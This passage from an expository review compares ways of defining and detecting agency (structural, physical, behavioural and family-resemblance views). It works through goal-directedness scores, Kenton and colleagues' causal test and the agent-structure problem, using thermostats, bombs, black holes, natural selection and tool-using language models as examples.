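The result can also depend on what counts as an observation. The controller that swaps its buttons after two failures in a row is an agent if only the present temperature counts, because the rule it settles on changes with the wiring. If past temperatures and presses also count, it is not an agent, because it follows one fixed rule in both kinds of house.

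The guarantee that the procedure finds the right agents assumes that every agent always makes the best choice and that different agents have different goals. If a person and a robot helper share a goal, the procedure treats them as one agent. It can also miss an agent that affects its own goal only through another agent's response.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they calculate a score. The user supplies a model of the environment and chooses which variables might be decisions and which might be targets. For each level of success at a goal, the method finds the most random policy that achieves that level. It then selects the policy that best predicts the system's behaviour. The score is how much better that policy predicts the behaviour than random guessing does.

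Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives the mouse's choices an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. If the goal is unknown, the method tries every goal involving the chosen targets and keeps the highest score.

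MacDermott and colleagues measured the goal-directedness of policies in a grid with a cliff and a gusting wind. Scores fell as they made a policy more random. Scores also fell when they enlarged the area that counted as success, because doing well at an easier task is weaker evidence of pursuing it.

In the example room, the thermostat rule is the only optimal way to keep the room mild, so over a long run it scores about 0.69 per decision on this measure, the highest possible. But the jammed heater gets the same score for keeping the room hot, because "always on" is the only optimal policy for that goal. The measure therefore cannot distinguish a jammed heater from a planner with the goal "hot". The thermostat also gets the same score for the goal of avoiding a mild room as for the goal of keeping one. MacDermott and colleagues note that putting a minus sign on the scores of policies that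 do worse than chance would separate pursuing a goal from avoiding it.

The choice of targets matters even more, because every policy without random choices gets the maximum score if its own actions are the target. A language model's score for the text it writes would therefore mean little. A system may also score low because nobody thought to measure the variable it pursues. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as evidence of goal-directedness, and a low score does not rule it out. The method requires running other policies in the environment, and it may take too much computation for large systems.

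### Rules that change with use

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a condition that every agent must meet, though some non-agents may meet it too. They sort systems into three classes. A Class I system has no memory and passes on its input, perhaps amplified or with some noise. A Class II system has a memory and transforms its input in a way that nobody could reverse, but the transformation follows a fixed rule. In a Class III system, the transformation itself changes as a result of the system's own output:

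*Rₜ* = *Tₜ*[*Iₜ*] + noise, and *Tₜ*₊₁ = *G*(*Tₜ*, *Rₜ*).

Here *I* is the input, *R* is the response, *T* is the transformation and *G* is the rule by which *T* changes. Only Class III systems can be agents.

To find a system's class, a researcher feeds it a repeating signal and plots the output against the input. The plot shows straight lines if the system has no memory, a loop if it has memory, and a drifting loop if it adapts. Kagan and colleagues simulated a thermostat, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on past currents) and a memristor that also adjusts its sensitivity to its own recent activity. The self-adjusting memristor is in Class III, so even one modified circuit component can meet the condition.

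The paper puts the classic on/off thermostat in Class I but the "bang-bang" thermostat, which also only switches on and off, in Class II. The thermostat in its simulation follows a fixed switching timetable whatever its input, unlike a real thermostat.

The line between Class II and Class III also depends on what counts as the system's memory. If the adaptive memristor's changing sensitivity is part of its memory, one fixed rule covers everything it does, and it falls into Class II. Any Class III system can be redescribed as Class II by treating *T* as part of the memory and *G* as the fixed rule. Kagan and colleagues reject Abel and colleagues' view that agency depends on a frame of reference, because it would mean that agency is not an objective feature of a system. But Kagan and colleagues' own classes seem to depend on a similar choice about what to count as memory.

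Someone has to divide the world into systems or variables before any of these tests can be applied. The tests from Orseau's and Kagan's groups need a system with known inputs and outputs, and MacDermott's needs candidate decisions and targets. Kenton's procedure can identify which variables are decisions, but it needs an existing list of variables and a way to alter how each one works.

### The same cases under the four views

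The table applies each view's criteria to nine cases. Some answers are inferences, since the defenders of these views have not given a verdict on every case.

| System | Shared architecture | Shared physical organisation | Useful description | Family without a core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Barely | Marginal |
| Black hole | No | No | No, physics predicts it better | No |
| Nuclear bomb | No | No | No | No |
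| Pathogen | No | Yes for bacteria, doubtful for viruses | Sometimes | Marginal for viruses |
| Bacterium | No known planner | Yes | Yes, for simple goals | Yes |
| Natural selection | Doubtful | No, it has no boundary | Sometimes | Marginal |
| Ant colony or company | Possibly, if the parts can be spread out | Possibly | Yes, if treating it as one agent predicts well | Yes |
| Lookup table that behaves like an agent | No | No | Yes | Marginal |
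| Language model that uses tools | Partly, since some models plan on some tasks | No | Yes | Yes |

The architectural and physical views lead to nearly opposite answers for the bacterium and the language model. The bacterium maintains itself but has no known planner. Some language models plan, but none maintains the computers it runs on. A definition could fit both views only by requiring both properties, which would exclude both systems, or by accepting either one, which would give up the idea of a single shared structure.

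### Bombs, black holes, pathogens and natural selection

In the discussion under *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Flint and other readers looked for systems that meet Wentworth's premise but have no world model or search process. The premise requires a system to robustly steer distant parts of the world into a small region of their state space.

A nuclear bomb has a large and reliable effect on distant objects, but whether it hits a narrow target depends on how we describe the outcome. The person who suggested the example conceded that the bomb scatters objects into a high-entropy arrangement, and another reader pointed out that "high entropy" more or less means a large region of state space. Under that description, the target is not narrow. But if we record only whether each building is standing, the bomb takes a town from many possible arrangements to a single one, in which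 every building is flat.

A better reply was that the bomb succeeds because almost nothing can withstand that much energy. The premise could require a system's actions to suit the situation it starts from. That would exclude the bomb, which does the same thing everywhere, and the jammed heater.

A black hole also draws matter from a wide area into a small region, and it has no obvious place for a world model. The reader who suggested it wanted Wentworth to make clear what counts. The condition about suiting actions to the situation would probably exclude a black hole, because a black hole pulls on everything according to the same law. Flint has elsewhere defined an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations, and a black hole may fit that definition. Kenton and colleagues object that the definition leaves open which part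 of the system is the agent. Flint also proposed redirectability, which means that a system can be pointed at another target. This would help to exclude black holes, but Kenton and colleagues could not see how to use it to find decisions.

A pathogen could make a whole population cough without planning anything. One reply is that it does this robustly only until people become immune or develop a vaccine. Similarly, a program that uses a security flaw to take over other computers succeeds only until someone fixes the flaw. A pathogen that evolves around each defence is more robust, but much of the steering then comes from natural selection.

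Natural selection was the hardest case for a reader who had answered the other examples. A species may spread across a continent and change every place it reaches. One can think of the generations that adapted beforehand as the system, and the individual animals as messages or missiles it sends out. Natural selection has something like a world model, because the animals' DNA suits the conditions their ancestors faced. It also has something like planning, though it is very short-sighted. The reader suspected that "world model" and "planning" might be the wrong concepts.

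Natural selection seems to pass a version of Kenton and colleagues' test. When soot darkened the trees near English factories, dark peppered moths became common, and when the air grew cleaner, pale moths recovered. If wing colour had no effect on survival, darker bark would not have led to darker moths. So the population's wing colour changes because of its effect on survival, although no moth chooses its colour. The result is like the one for the thermostat and its engineer, except that nothing in the process foresees the change.

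One contributor doubted that the right algorithm is enough for agency. A general program for modelling the world and searching over plans already exists, but on an ordinary computer connected to sensors and motors it would be too slow to do anything interesting. Planning is therefore not enough to control distant things, but it might still be necessary, and Wentworth wanted someone to prove or disprove that it is. The architectural view favours calling this program a weak agent, since it has the right parts, while a definition that starts from agent-like behaviour favours not calling it an agent at all.

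### Colonies, companies and language models

It is hard to say whether an ant colony or a company is one agent or many. If all the ants in a colony share a goal, Kenton and colleagues' procedure would group their decisions into one agent. That may be right for a colony, but the procedure would also treat two strangers who independently work for the same outcome as one agent. A shared goal is therefore not enough to make a group a single agent. Defenders of the physical view could also require the group to maintain itself, and defenders of the architectural view could require its members to use a common plan.

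The boundary of a language model that uses tools is similarly open to question. The system could be the network alone, or the network with its instructions, its saved notes and the programs it can run. If the network's weights stay fixed while the notes change, only the larger system keeps a lasting record of what it has learned.

Suppose someone tells such a model that the command for deleting a file now restores it. If the model changes its commands accordingly, it seems to pass Kenton and colleagues' test. They count people as agents partly because people usually adapt when told that the consequences of their actions have changed. But the model's weights are frozen, and Kenton and colleagues say that a network with a fixed policy is generally not an agent. Whether the model counts as an agent depends on whether the message changes its policy or is just another input to that policy. The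 same ambiguity affects the button-swapping controller.

### Whether agency has a threshold

Computer science has weaker and stronger definitions of *agent*. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the idea of a spectrum of agency to Wooldridge and Jennings, who distinguished two notions in 1995. The weak notion requires a system to act autonomously, interact with other agents, respond to its surroundings and take the initiative. The stronger one adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings also noted that no definition was universally accepted. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) adopts a deliberately weak definition that allows any goal and counts all living things, including bacteria, as agents.

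A number between 0 and 1 can measure an observer's confidence that a system is an agent, rather than the system's degree of agency. When Orseau and colleagues' triangle moved at random, they calculated a probability of 0.08 that it was an agent, which means the observer was fairly confident it was a device.

MacDermott and colleagues' score comes in degrees, but it adds up over decisions. A thermostat that makes 1,000 on/off decisions can score up to 693, while a person choosing between two job offers can score at most 0.69, only because the thermostat's decisions provide more evidence. Altair's proposed measure of agent structure would rank systems by their internal organisation instead, but it is still undefined.

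Most of these views suggest a way to measure how much of an agent a system is. On the architectural view, a system could be more of an agent if its search process accepts more kinds of goal, and on the physical view, if it needs more information to keep existing. Someone who follows Dennett could measure how much attributing a goal to a system shortens the description of its behaviour. These scales would not all rank a bacterium and a chess program in the same order. On the family view, there is no reason to expect a single scale, since a system may have more of one trait and less of another.

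### Material and history

Kagan and colleagues share the architectural view's assumption that what an agent is made of doesn't matter, since they want to describe brain cells grown in a dish and computer networks in the same terms. Defenders of the physical view can accept that agents could be made of many materials, but they require the material to do real physical work, so they would not count a simulated bacterium as an agent.

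In Kenton and colleagues' treatment of the thermostat, whether a system is an agent also depends on its history. Two identical metal strips would do exactly the same thing in identical rooms, even if one was made in a factory and the other formed by chance in a scrapyard. But if the wiring had been different, the factory's engineers would have made a different strip, while the scrapyard would have produced the same one. Of the two systems, each consisting of a strip and its origin, only the factory one is therefore an agent.

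A system's history can explain why it is good at its task, but doesn't change what it will do next unless its makers are still around to modify it. A definition that includes the makers should therefore call the whole process an agent, rather than the finished system. Kenton and colleagues make this distinction, and consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their direction from whatever created them.

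### Whether inspection can overrule behaviour

If agency consists in having a particular structure, someone can discover that a system was never an agent by examining its internal workings. A lookup table might pass every behavioural test its rows cover, but it would still not be an agent on the architectural view. On Dennett's view, the table would remain an agent after the inspection, as long as attributing beliefs and desires to it predicted its behaviour well.

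Behaviour can also hide agency. Kagan and colleagues give the example of an excellent poker player who loses because of bad cards but would have won with better ones. The result of one game is weak evidence of the player's ability, so they conclude that behaviour alone is not an adequate test. This is a good argument against relying on a few observations, but a weaker one against behavioural tests in general, because an observer could watch the player through thousands of hands.

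The jammed heater and a planner with the goal "hot" make a better case for inspecting a system's internals, because they behave the same unless someone changes the room or the goal. MacDermott and colleagues accept that studying mechanisms could have advantages over their own method, which they hope to apply to a network's internal activity as well as its behaviour. For now, they consider behavioural tests more practical, because researchers can only partly work out the algorithms inside networks.

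### Whether behaviour carries over to new situations

According to *Behavior versus structure*, agent-like behaviour on some inputs does not guarantee agent-like behaviour on others, but agent-like structure does. The first claim is right, since the metal strip stops behaving like an agent when someone reverses the wiring. The second is too strong. The engineer's controller has the right parts, but if nobody corrects it, it will search over its old table and keep pressing "on" in a cold room, just like the strip. Its world model must also be able to update, and even then the controller may fail if the change is too sudden or too different from anything the model can represent.

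A system may also turn out to have a different goal in a new situation from the one an observer expected. Suppose the cheese has always been next to a lamp. MacDermott and colleagues' measure will give the same score to a mouse that seeks the lamp and one that seeks the cheese. If someone moves the cheese and leaves the lamp, only the mouse that seeks the cheese will follow it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changes like this, which are central to Kenton and colleagues' method, might separate true goals from those that merely fit the behaviour seen so far.

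Two policies that differ only in their first action can get behavioural scores that differ by any amount if that action leads them into different parts of the environment. A claim that a system is an agent therefore needs to state the range of conditions it covers. "This thermostat keeps the room mild with normal wiring" is a safe prediction from the thermostat's past behaviour. Extending the claim to reversed wiring requires testing the thermostat with its wiring reversed or finding a mechanism inside it that would detect the change and respond.

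### What would make a definition convincing

Altair hopes that a theorem could settle the definition of an agent. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, he compares the task to Claude Shannon's work on information. Shannon derived his measure of information from a few intuitive axioms, and people found the derivation a very good reason to accept the measure.

One of Shannon's axioms is that splitting a choice into stages should not change the total uncertainty. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Someone could choose among them in a single draw. They could also toss a fair coin, take the first outcome on heads, and on tails choose between the other two with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The second choice has an entropy of 0.92 bits but happens only half the time, so the total is 1.46 bits. The entropy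 formula gives the same figure for the single draw. Apart from the choice of unit, it is the only formula that meets all of Shannon's axioms.

Altair suggests that if an intuitive criterion for robustly steering the world implied one particular structure, people would have a reason to define agents by that structure. He would find it equally exciting if someone proved the opposite by describing a policy that performs robustly well without any agent structure.

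Existing measures have not reached Shannon's standard. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their score has three sensible properties: rescaling the utility function does not change it, it runs from zero for random behaviour to a maximum for uniquely optimal behaviour, and it is zero for anything the system cannot affect. But other scores have these properties too. For example, if we square the score and divide by its maximum, the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time gets 0.05 instead of 0.19.

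People may find it harder to agree on axioms for agents than they did for information. If an axiom requires actions to suit the situation, the bomb is not an agent but the thermostat is. The thermostat no longer counts if the system must also adapt when its actions have different effects, but natural selection may. Someone who is sure that one of these classifications is wrong can reject the axiom behind it, even if the proof based on that axiom is valid.
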